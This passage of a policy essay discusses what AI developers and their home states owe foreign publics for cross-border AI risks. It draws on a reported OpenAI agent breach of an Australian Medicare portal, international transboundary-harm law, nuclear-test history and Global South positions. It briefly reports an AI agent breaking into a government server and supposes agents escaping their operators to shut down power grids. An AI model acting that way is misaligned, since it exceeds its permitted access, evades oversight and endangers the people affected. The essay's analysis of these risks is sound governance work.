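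Australia had no say over the test. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company wanted democratic societies to "have a say in how this technology develops" and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Altman had declined to appear before the inquiry (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Any say Australia gets will come mainly from its own parliament, which expects to consider an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law can bind OpenAI whether or not the company welcomes it.

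Soon after the breach became public, OpenAI promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since he disclosed the breach. He had also said OpenAI would face legal consequences.

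OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous. Australia is a rich market whose government wants American AI companies to invest, and Pearlman cites an August survey in which 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 percent as an opportunity. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". If its next agent breaks into a ministry in Monrovia, Liberians will be owed the same treatment, but they will have much less to offer the company. If direct answers depend on a company's goodwill, people in larger markets may get better ones, just as stronger governments get better bargains.

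### A switch in place of a reason

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, has asked for protections that depend less on goodwill. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said the power to stop using a model must be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, 2026).

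The payment would be a remedy, but the switch would give Barbados a form of control, which it could use without first deciding whether the company's reasons were good or even honest. By Pettit's standard, though, Barbados would have to be able to operate the switch itself. If the company only promised to cut off access on request, Barbados would still depend on its goodwill, like the town whose upstream neighbour lowers the water when asked.

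A condition of sale also covers only what a country buys. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not for sale. It got in through a public website, so cancelling every ChatGPT account in Australia would not have kept it out. Mottley's switch would protect Barbados from a product it relies on, but not from a system that a company is testing in California.

If hospitals in Bridgetown ran on the model, using the switch to avoid a merely possible danger might also harm patients at once. A small country's threat to stop buying would put little pressure on a large company unless other buyers set the same condition.

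Mottley's government would still need someone to tell it about the emergency before it could know when to use the switch. Even with a perfect switch in June, Australia would have had no reason to use it until September. A right to cut off a model can therefore replace a justification, since a government may act on its own judgement of the danger, but the government would still need an explanation.

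### The case against direct dealings

Mottley also said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in the concentration of power. Someone who agrees with her might prefer that companies not address foreign publics at all. Nobody elected Altman to decide with Australians how much risk they should bear, and the Australians who talked to him would have no authority to decide for the rest. The expert quoted in Scimex says Albanese has warned that Australia cannot outsource its sovereignty to foreign technology companies.

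A company that explains itself to a foreign public is usually also selling to it. At the Sydney inquiry, an opposition MP asked Kwon for a 60-second pitch to Australian parents and workers, and Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. OpenAI is also helping to pay for the cyber defences of a country that is deciding how strictly to regulate it. Neither is improper in itself, but if companies win over foreign voters with promises and gifts, elected governments may find it harder to regulate those companies.

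Direct dealings can also interfere with a government's response. According to Information Age, the tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. An early announcement could have alerted criminals to a security flaw that Services Australia had not yet fixed.

These objections count strongly against a company bargaining with a foreign public, but much less against its telling that public what happened. OpenAI needed no mandate to say that its model had broken into a server. It could respect the elected government by first telling an official who would read the message the same day, and by publishing the facts once the agency had repaired the flaw. Publication matters even more where the government is not elected, because if the company told only the general who had accepted cheap AI for his country, his people might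 never hear what happened. What states must tell one another about such dangers is a separate question of international law.

Telling the government first did not have to keep Australians waiting long. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August, and Australian officials had taken as long as they did in September, Albanese's office would have known by 21 August and the public before the end of the month.

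## What states already owe each other for dangers that cross borders

Lawyers developed the rules on cross-border danger for smoke, rivers and sea mines, long before an AI agent could break into a foreign government's server. The rules still matter for AI because they show which demands governments have been willing to accept from one another. If states already have to warn their neighbours about dangerous factories and consult them about precautions, a similar duty for AI would have a precedent in law as well as a basis in philosophy.

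### Smoke from a Canadian smelter

Sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border, drifted down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to a tribunal.

In its final decision in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct. If the same principle covers AI, the American government cannot avoid responsibility for serious harm OpenAI causes in Australia on the ground that OpenAI is a private company.

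The tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of injury, a standard it took from cases about pollution between US states. This standard was workable for sulphur dioxide, which experts could measure. Even so, the United States failed to prove that any damage occurred between 1937 and 1940, and the tribunal refused to make Canada pay for the American investigations. Victims of an AI catastrophe could not gather such evidence in time for it to help them.

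The tribunal described a Swiss case that is more useful for dangers that have not yet caused harm. The canton of Solothurn sued neighbouring Aargau over a shooting range that endangered Solothurn's territory, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting. Aargau then planned safety improvements. Solothurn wanted all danger removed, but the court said this went too far, since absolutely safe ranges existed only in mountain valleys. It required Aargau to take the same precautions near the border as it took for ranges in its interior.

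Requiring equal care on both sides of a border would stop a government from testing its most dangerous AI systems only on foreigners. But it would do little to protect people abroad if the government were careless with everyone, as it might be if its own people expected most of the profits.

### Which risks count

Sixty years after the Trail decision, the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft rules for the UN General Assembly, turned the duty of prevention into a procedure. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country, whether or not the two countries share a border. The Commission measured risk by combining how likely an accident is with how bad it would be.

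Its definition includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It covers a paper mill that will probably pollute a neighbouring country's river, and a nuclear plant with a small chance of a meltdown. It does not cover a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. An AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would easily meet this part of the definition.

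The articles apply even to a government that sincerely believes the danger is a hoax. The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so an activity can be risky even if the people running it are unaware of the danger. States also have to keep looking for such activities, because a reservoir that was safe when it opened, for example, may become dangerous after an earthquake.

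Once there is a risk, the state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least minimise the chance of it. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that has taken the care the risk calls for has not broken the law if an accident happens anyway. More dangerous activities require more care, and the Commission expected more from rich states with well-developed institutions than from poor ones.

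The United States once argued for a demanding version of due diligence. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built a warship called the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral. In the arbitration that followed, Britain said it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the size of the matter. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal seemed to prefer the American definition, and complained that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were too weak. On that reasoning, the American government could not excuse itself for allowing a dangerous AI system by saying that no American law prohibited it.

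The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who had led the International Law Commission's work on the subject, records in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly "took note" of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty that states had concluded on the basis of the draft. The basic duty of prevention still binds states as customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The more detailed parts of the procedure have less authority.

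### Assessing, warning and consulting

For the government that wanted to build a dam above a foreign town, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The government requires a permit for the dam, even if a private company is building it.
2. Before granting the permit, it obtains an assessment of the possible harm across the border. The company may do the work, but the government accepts responsibility for the conclusions.
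3. If the assessment shows a significant risk, the government notifies the country downstream and sends it the assessment, with the data and analysis behind it. It then waits up to six months for a reply before it decides.
4. If either government asks, the two consult in good faith and look for precautions that both can accept.
5. If they can't agree, the upstream government may go ahead, but it must still take the other country's interests into account.
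6. While the dam operates, the governments keep exchanging information, and the upstream government prepares for emergencies.

The duty to warn is the oldest part of this procedure and the easiest to apply to AI. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held in 1949 that Albania should have warned the ships. It based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", which are not limited to mines. If American officials learned that an AI agent was about to disable hospitals in Liberia, the same considerations would require them to tell the Liberian government.

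Consultation is more demanding. The Commission said it must not be a mere formality and that governments should seek an equitable balance of their interests. The factors they should weigh include the size of the risk, the means of preventing or repairing the harm, the benefits to the country running the activity, and whether similar results could be achieved more safely. They should also consider who is willing to pay for precautions and what standards the endangered country applies to the same activity at home. In the earlier example, Kenya could therefore cite its own ban on uncontrollable AI when it objected to an American system. A rival developer state with no such ban would have a weaker case.

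The Commission did not say how much weight each factor should have. It allowed governments to compare the advantages for one country with the potential harm to another, without requiring the country that benefits to share them. In the earlier example of an AI programme that made its developer's people 58 units better off and everyone else 8 units worse off, a government could argue that the balance favoured going ahead. Rawls and Scanlon would both ask why the people made worse off should accept that comparison.

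This timetable would also be hard to apply to AI. The Commission expected most hazardous activities to concern only a few states, and suggested sharing information through international organisations when there were many. An AI catastrophe would concern every state. Companies sometimes release new models within weeks of each other, so a six-month wait before each permit would slow the industry considerably. A developer state could more realistically consult other governments about a general limit on risk, and then report whether each new system stayed within it.

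### The limit to physical consequences

The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission wanted to leave out monetary and social policies, so the US central bank does not have to notify Argentina before it raises interest rates. This partly answers the statist's worry that a duty to outsiders would cover almost everything a large country does, since lawyers also had to limit the duty and did so without giving it up.

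The articles are awkward to apply to AI, however, because the International Law Commission reads them as covering only activities that have a physical quality, and only harm that flows from that quality. Its example is a stockpile of weapons, which the articles cover because it might blow up by accident, not because someone might use the weapons in a war.

A terrorist who designs a pathogen with the help of an AI model still has to decide to make and release it, so this case resembles the use of the weapons. An AI agent that escapes its operators and shuts down a foreign power grid is more like the accidental explosion, because nobody decides to cause the harm. The harm is also physical, since patients die when their ventilators stop. But the developer state could argue that the danger comes from the instructions the system sends, not from any physical property of its chips. It could add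 that the articles were meant for explosions, fumes and floods. The text of the articles does not clearly refute these arguments.

The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the articles on either reading, since OpenAI's model caused no physical damage. Australia would do better to rely on another rule from the case about the mines, that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This rule is not limited to physical harm, but it applies only if the state knew of the acts. OpenAI itself did not learn of the breach for weeks, so Australia would find it hard to show that the American government knew.

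### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly, applied the duty of prevention to climate change. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. The Court relied on an existing rule, whereas Hyunseop Kim had needed a new principle to deal with climate change in Rawls's theory. A developer state can therefore no longer argue that a danger falls outside the duty simply because it is global.

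The Court explained that due diligence requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but does not require it to succeed. The state must adopt appropriate rules, which may have to be precautionary, and enforce them vigilantly. It should also take account of the science and of international standards, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. How much a state must do depends partly on its capabilities, so for AI the heaviest burden would fall on the United States and China.

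States also have a customary duty to co-operate in protecting the environment, because separate efforts may achieve little. This reasoning fits AI well, since one cautious country cannot protect itself from a reckless one. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole. A country can therefore object to a breach even if another country suffers more from it.

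The opinion is less helpful to outsiders than it first appears. It is not binding, and it concerns harm to the environment, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill people without damaging the environment. The Court also set a stringent standard for climate change because science had "indisputably established" the risk. An American official could quote this passage against a Liberian one, since scientists agree far less about the risk from AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI may eventually produce such agreement, but Bengio's claim that science cannot guarantee safety is much weaker than a claim that science has established the danger.

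### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether it could cause human extinction. They combine environmental law with human rights law, roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think that AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the chance is not zero.
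2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.
3. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies to dangerous technology as well as to the environment.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
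5. When a threat is grave but uncertain, the precautionary principle tells states how to fulfil that duty.
6. States must therefore regulate AI now, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

Precaution is most persuasive when proof would come too late. During climate negotiations in 1991, when the science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador said on behalf of small island states, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Twenty years later, judges of the law of the sea tribunal advised that due diligence requires states sponsoring seabed mining to act on plausible indications of a risk, even when the evidence is insufficient.

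Unlike precaution alone, the right to life comes with courts and committees that can hear complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters, where the threat does not come from a person, so a developer state could not excuse itself by saying that an AI system had acted on its own.

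Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the dangers of AI, set up licensing and supervision, and investigate and prosecute when something goes wrong, but they leave the details to others. They also accept that human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, so a state has to control the companies in its territory.

The third step is the weakest. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues report both views and have good evidence that courts use precaution in public health cases, but a judge could accept that evidence and still hesitate to extend the principle to a danger whose existence is disputed.

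Human rights courts have also sometimes demanded more evidence. In a case about protecting people from attack, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to life. In another case, it rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station, partly because they had not shown that it put them in specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues prefer a more recent case, in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger to Torres Strait Islanders from seas that would rise over the next 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect them.

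Even if the precautionary principle applies, it doesn't settle how much a state must do. The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that regulation would sacrifice sure benefits to avoid speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues answer that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, himself supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a good answer to anyone who would do nothing, but a less complete one to a patient in Lagos whose disease AI might cure, because she has a right to life too and a long delay could kill her.

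Druzin and colleagues also give little argument for the state's duties to people abroad, which they cover in a single paragraph. They rely mainly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities in its territory. The Human Rights Committee has taken a similar view. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries, because those countries' emissions did not place the six under their jurisdiction. A Kenyan farmer suing over an American AI system would face a similar difficulty.

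A person abroad who brought a claim would face another obstacle because the most advanced AI is built in the United States and China. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but it denies that it owes duties under the treaty to people outside its territory, and it does not let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over either country.

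Druzin and colleagues could reply that the American government must protect Americans from extinction, and that doing so would protect Kenyans too. That is true, but a government acting only for its own citizens might still accept much more risk than the farmer would.

### Three tests and what outsiders were told

Governments and scientists had to decide what to tell outsiders about a possible catastrophe long before modern AI. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. Physicists had studied in secret whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody had asked or warned the rest of the world. Afterwards, the army told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. The best-known written analysis of the danger is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test, and it remained secret for years.

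The government had a serious reason for secrecy, since explaining the risk would have revealed the bomb to Japan. The International Law Commission later made a similar exception for information vital to protecting a state's national security or industrial secrets. But the state must share as much as it can, such as a general description of the danger. In 1945 even that might have revealed the project. A developer state today doesn't have that excuse, because everyone knows it is building advanced AI, and it can describe the danger without publishing a model's code.

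France began testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere over the Pacific in 1966, and some of the fallout reached Australia and New Zealand. France marked out danger zones for ships and aircraft, but maintained that the tests did no harm and broke no law. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which told it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case was being considered. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and continued testing.

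In 1974 French leaders publicly announced that future tests would take place underground. The Court held that these statements bound France and that there was nothing left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the fallout had been unlawful. Australia and New Zealand still got most of what they wanted. The people living closest to the tests, in French Polynesia, had no government of their own that could bring a case.

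When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that a state whose activity creates a danger should have to prove the activity is safe, since that state usually holds the information. Druzin and colleagues borrow his argument, which would be very useful to outsiders who cannot inspect an AI system. But in a 2010 case the Court said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

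CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was much more open about its Large Hadron Collider. Before the machine started in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. CERN published safety reports in 2003 and 2008. Their main argument was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. Critics pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the collider might stay. Physicists answered that much denser stars would have trapped the black holes made by cosmic rays and been destroyed if the critics were right, but these stars still exist.

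| | Explanation | Justification | Say | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic test, 1945 | None, and a false story afterwards | None | None | None planned for a global disaster |
| French tests, 1966–74 | Warnings to ships and aircraft | A claim that the tests were harmless and lawful | A court case that France refused to attend | A promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, but no damages |
| CERN's collider, 2008 | Published safety reports | An argument that anyone could check | None for most of the world | None possible for the worst case |

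CERN's reports show that an organisation can give outsiders its reasons without giving them a vote or stopping the project. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues later warned that when a report puts a risk close to zero, the chance of a mistake in the report may be greater than the risk itself. This is a strong reason to publish such reports, because outsiders can then check them for mistakes. In 1945 only people with access to the secret work could check it.

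AI developers would find it harder to follow CERN's example. They have no natural record of similar events to point to, as CERN had with cosmic rays. They also have products to protect from competitors, which CERN did not. But they could still publish the evidence they have and acknowledge its limits, so that outsiders could see how much weaker the case for safety was than CERN's.

### Who can demand an answer

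Under the Commission's articles, a country that has received no warning can ask for an assessment. Liberia, for example, could do so if it had reasonable grounds to think that an American AI project endangered it and set them out in writing. If the United States believed that it had no duty to notify Liberia, it would have to send back a documented explanation. Liberia could then insist on consultations and, during them, ask for feasible precautions. Where appropriate, the United States would have to suspend the project for a reasonable time.

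The requirement to explain in writing is the closest the articles come to a duty to give reasons, and it does not depend on what Liberia can offer in return. But the United States only has to explain why it thinks there is no significant risk to Liberia. If it admits that there is one, it must consult Liberia and balance interests, but it doesn't have to show that Liberians could accept the result as equals. Liberia also can't veto the project, because the Commission feared that an endangered state might otherwise block a useful activity by refusing to negotiate honestly.

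Individuals have weaker claims than states do. In the Trail case, the tribunal treated the American claim as one for damage to the national territory, not as a collection of claims by farmers. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that individuals can hold a state responsible for climate damage only if a specific treaty or other legal instrument gives them that right. A new treaty on AI could give individuals a similar right, which they lack under general international law.

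In its one provision for the public, the Commission said that states should inform the people an activity is likely to affect, including those abroad, and find out what they think. The woman from Kazanistan's minority who wrote to Washington about crowded cities would therefore have had a right to information and to a chance to present her views, though not to a reply. But if direct contact is not practical, the information may go through her own government, which might keep it from her.

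People abroad should also be able to use the courts of the country that endangers them on the same terms as its citizens. This would help a Liberian only if American law already let Americans challenge the same AI system. Her government would have trouble suing at the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either, so Liberia could sue either country there over AI only if that country agreed or a treaty provided for it.

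## Who can speak for the people outside

Suppose the American government sends Liberia a 300-page assessment of a new AI system and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. Somebody has to read the assessment, look for weak assumptions and write back. Whoever does this is also judging, on behalf of more than five million Liberians, whether the reasons are good enough.

Liberia's government is the obvious candidate to speak for Liberians, but it has few AI experts, and its interests may differ from those of its people. An international body could hire the experts, but Liberians could not vote them out. Researchers could also ask Liberians themselves, through polls or assemblies, but no government would have to act on the answers.

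### What governments asked for in 2026

Most governments without frontier AI, the most advanced kind, have only recently begun to talk about it at the UN. Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, counted 135 leaders, up from three in 2017, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI, allAfrica reports.

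These figures show that governments now care about AI, but not what they want from it, because a president who asks for a data centre counts the same as one who asks for a ban.

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, spoke mostly about danger when he addressed the Security Council in September. He said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, and that any technology affecting war and sovereignty was its business. The News International reports that he also warned against regulating AI either too much or too little. So the woman in Monrovia had someone to speak for her, but he had no veto and nobody had to answer him.

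Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked the Council for a part in writing the rules. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports her view that developing countries should not simply receive standards they did not adequately help make. Like defenders of the all-affected principle, she wanted a say in the rules as well as reasons for them.

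Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the General Assembly debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is accountable for harm. A country that develops AI could answer his question about benefits by sending Bangladesh money, but it would still have to answer the other three.

Many outsiders live in rich countries, whose governments have led some of the strongest calls for control. In September, Finland and Norway persuaded 20 other countries to join them in declaring that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). By November, 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, had signed, along with the European Commission. Russia also told the UN Security Council that humans must stay in control of AI, but it wanted each state to choose its own controls and international talks to proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭 2026,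 *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, in Chinese). If every state has to agree, a single state that develops AI can block any limit on itself.

### Asking for safety and asking for access

At the Bridgetown summit in November, which Barbados hosted with the UN, participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The summit's call to action had "AI safety" in its title, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports only its appeal for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity.

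Demands for access to AI are often louder than demands about its risks. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, told Kawamori that developing countries fear falling permanently behind. The World Bank has said that AI could let them achieve a century of development in a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is far lower, a gain of about 4 percent over ten years, but even that would pay for many clinics. It is also easier for a minister to show voters a new computing centre than a catastrophe that was avoided.

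Some demands for access are also demands for safety. Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Gill's figures support her point, with 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a ministry in a country with no such team, a prompt and honest email from the company might have done little good.

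The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. An American company's safety tests in English may not show how its model answers a question in Kpelle, which many Liberians speak. Liberia would need computers and trained people to find out. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, made the related point that access to technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it (*Bastian*, The Tribune, 2026).

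A pool of GPUs in West Africa would not make a system in California any less likely to escape. Developer states can even offer access to computing power in exchange for silence. Suppose a strict international limit on catastrophic risk would be worth 10 units to each of 130 developing countries, and each government that votes for it makes it half a percentage point more likely to pass. If one government gives up its vote, its own people lose an expected 0.05 units. If a developer state offers that government computing power worth 1 unit to abstain, it should accept if it considers only its own people. But if all 130 governments accept, the limit becomes 65 percentage points less likely to pass, and each country gains 1 unit but loses an expected 6.5.

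The problem in this example arises without corruption, since every government is doing its best for its citizens. The governments would do better if they agreed in advance to bargain as a group and to negotiate access separately from safety. They could still ask for both, because a fair share of the benefits is part of what would make the risk acceptable.

### China's position

China presents itself as a champion of countries that want access to AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", and accused major powers of using their lead to pursue "digital hegemony". He wanted more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies. China had already backed this position with a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored in 2024. In July 2025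 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China hoped to host in Shanghai.

These positions also serve China's interests. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Beijing therefore gains when other governments see American dominance as the main problem. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download, so open-source cooperation brings them users and influence. None of this makes Fu's arguments wrong, and a Liberian hospital might benefit greatly from a free Chinese model.

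A published model also gives outsiders some independence. Liberian engineers could run it without asking anyone's permission, test it, and adapt it to Kpelle. But publication makes it harder to protect outsiders from what other people do with the model. If people found that it could help someone make a pathogen, neither its developer nor the Chinese government could delete every copy, and the cut-off that Mottley wanted as a condition of sale would not affect a copy on a stranger's computer.

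But China is a developer state too, so it also imposes risks on outsiders. Calling AI a shared asset supports outsiders' claim to its benefits, but doesn't settle whether Liberians may judge the risks that Chinese companies take. China did not support September's call for binding safety measures. Beijing could easily meet Fu's demand for public oversight of companies if its own regulators did the overseeing, but letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a much bigger concession.

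The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Such a deal could make everyone safer, but it would inform only the two developer states about each other's accidents, and Liberia's government would have to learn about them from the news. China can usefully speak for outsiders against American dominance, but it has the same conflict of interest as the United States over how much risk a developer state may run.

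### What the Global South has at stake

It would be reasonable to ask whether a government short of money for clinics should spend any of it on catastrophic AI risk. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that it should. They expect AI's effects to be worse in many of these countries because of problems the countries already have, such as weak state institutions, recurring wars and economies that depend on cheap labour. They describe six dangers:

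- **Poverty.** If AI can do office work and run factories, companies have less reason to send work to countries with low wages.
- **War.** AI could make armed conflicts larger, more frequent and more destructive. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone.
- **Repression.** Authoritarian governments could use AI to stay in power for longer.
- **Manipulation.** People who place a lot of trust in technology may be easier to deceive with it.
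- **Culture.** Systems built elsewhere could push local cultures further to the margins.
- **Loss of control.** Developers don't know how to make sure that the most advanced AI acts on good values, so it could kill many people, or even everyone.

The argument from existing problems works well for the first five dangers but less well for extinction, which would spare no country, however strong its institutions. It still applies to smaller catastrophes, since a pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people where hospitals are few, and the disruption from a cyberattack would last longer where nobody can repair the network. A government in the Global South therefore has more reason than most to fear the dangers short of extinction, and as much reason as any other to fear extinction itself.

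Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, reject the assumption that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil can play only a marginal role in addressing AI risks. They describe four ways these countries could make a difference.

Governments abroad may have some leverage because companies might train advanced AI in their countries. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, and four were among the 500 fastest in the world. However, little of the world's AI computing power is now outside the United States and China. Governments that host data centres for American companies may have more leverage than their share of computing power implies, since they can set conditions on what runs on their territory.

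Another source of influence is labour. Companies train models partly by paying people to rate the models' answers, and many of these workers live in the Global South. A government could require employers to protect these workers or to report what they see. But companies increasingly use other AI systems and automatic checks for this training, so this influence has probably shrunk since 2023.

Developers in these countries can also modify published models, and might make one dangerous. Their governments therefore have a duty to people abroad as well as some influence. If an engineer in São Paulo removed a model's safeguards and someone used the modified model to attack a hospital in Ohio, Americans would be the outsiders and Brazil would owe them an explanation.

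The strongest of the four claims is about international negotiations, in which developing countries have often had more influence than their wealth would suggest. They argued that public health should come before patents on medicines, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed that patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health. But in climate talks, some argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They might then use the same influence to weaken limits on risk.

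Governments can also set conditions on access to their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. OpenAI could ignore such a condition if Liberia set it, but much less easily if the European Union, India and Brazil set it together.

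### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present injustice

Some ethicists worry that governments that talk about extinction will neglect people whom AI is already harming. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make this case. They take their title from the fable of a creature that thinks the world is ending when something falls on its head, and starts a stampede. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

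1. Attention is limited, and predictions of human extinction attract a lot of it.
2. Many of these predictions come from the technology industry, which profits from AI and has a conflict of interest when it leads debates on ethics.
3. The people making the predictions are mostly white, male and Western, so they may overlook what matters elsewhere. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa or South America.
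4. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from past cases, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes, so it is easy to give the danger too much weight.
5. Talk of extinction therefore draws attention away from present harms, such as discrimination by AI systems and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

Altman and Amodei, two of the four people who briefed the Security Council in September, run companies that build frontier AI. If they decide which dangers governments discuss, they may leave out the ones that would cost their companies money now. Many of the speeches in which developing countries asked about access and accountability were attempts to widen the agenda.

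The objection is weaker against the claim that outsiders are owed reasons for catastrophic risks. Jecker and colleagues direct much of it at longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, and they reply to its defenders that people who never come to exist are not wronged. But an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, including those whom present injustice harms most, and a duty to justify the risk to a farmer in Kenya doesn't depend on his descendants. The objection also isn't evidence that the danger is small. It gives reasons to distrust some of the people who warn about the danger, but UN scientists and the government of Liberia have warned about it too.

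Nor do attention to catastrophe and attention to injustice always compete. Jecker and colleagues recommend taking extinction seriously alongside other concerns, and they describe a standard formula that shows how the two can overlap:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

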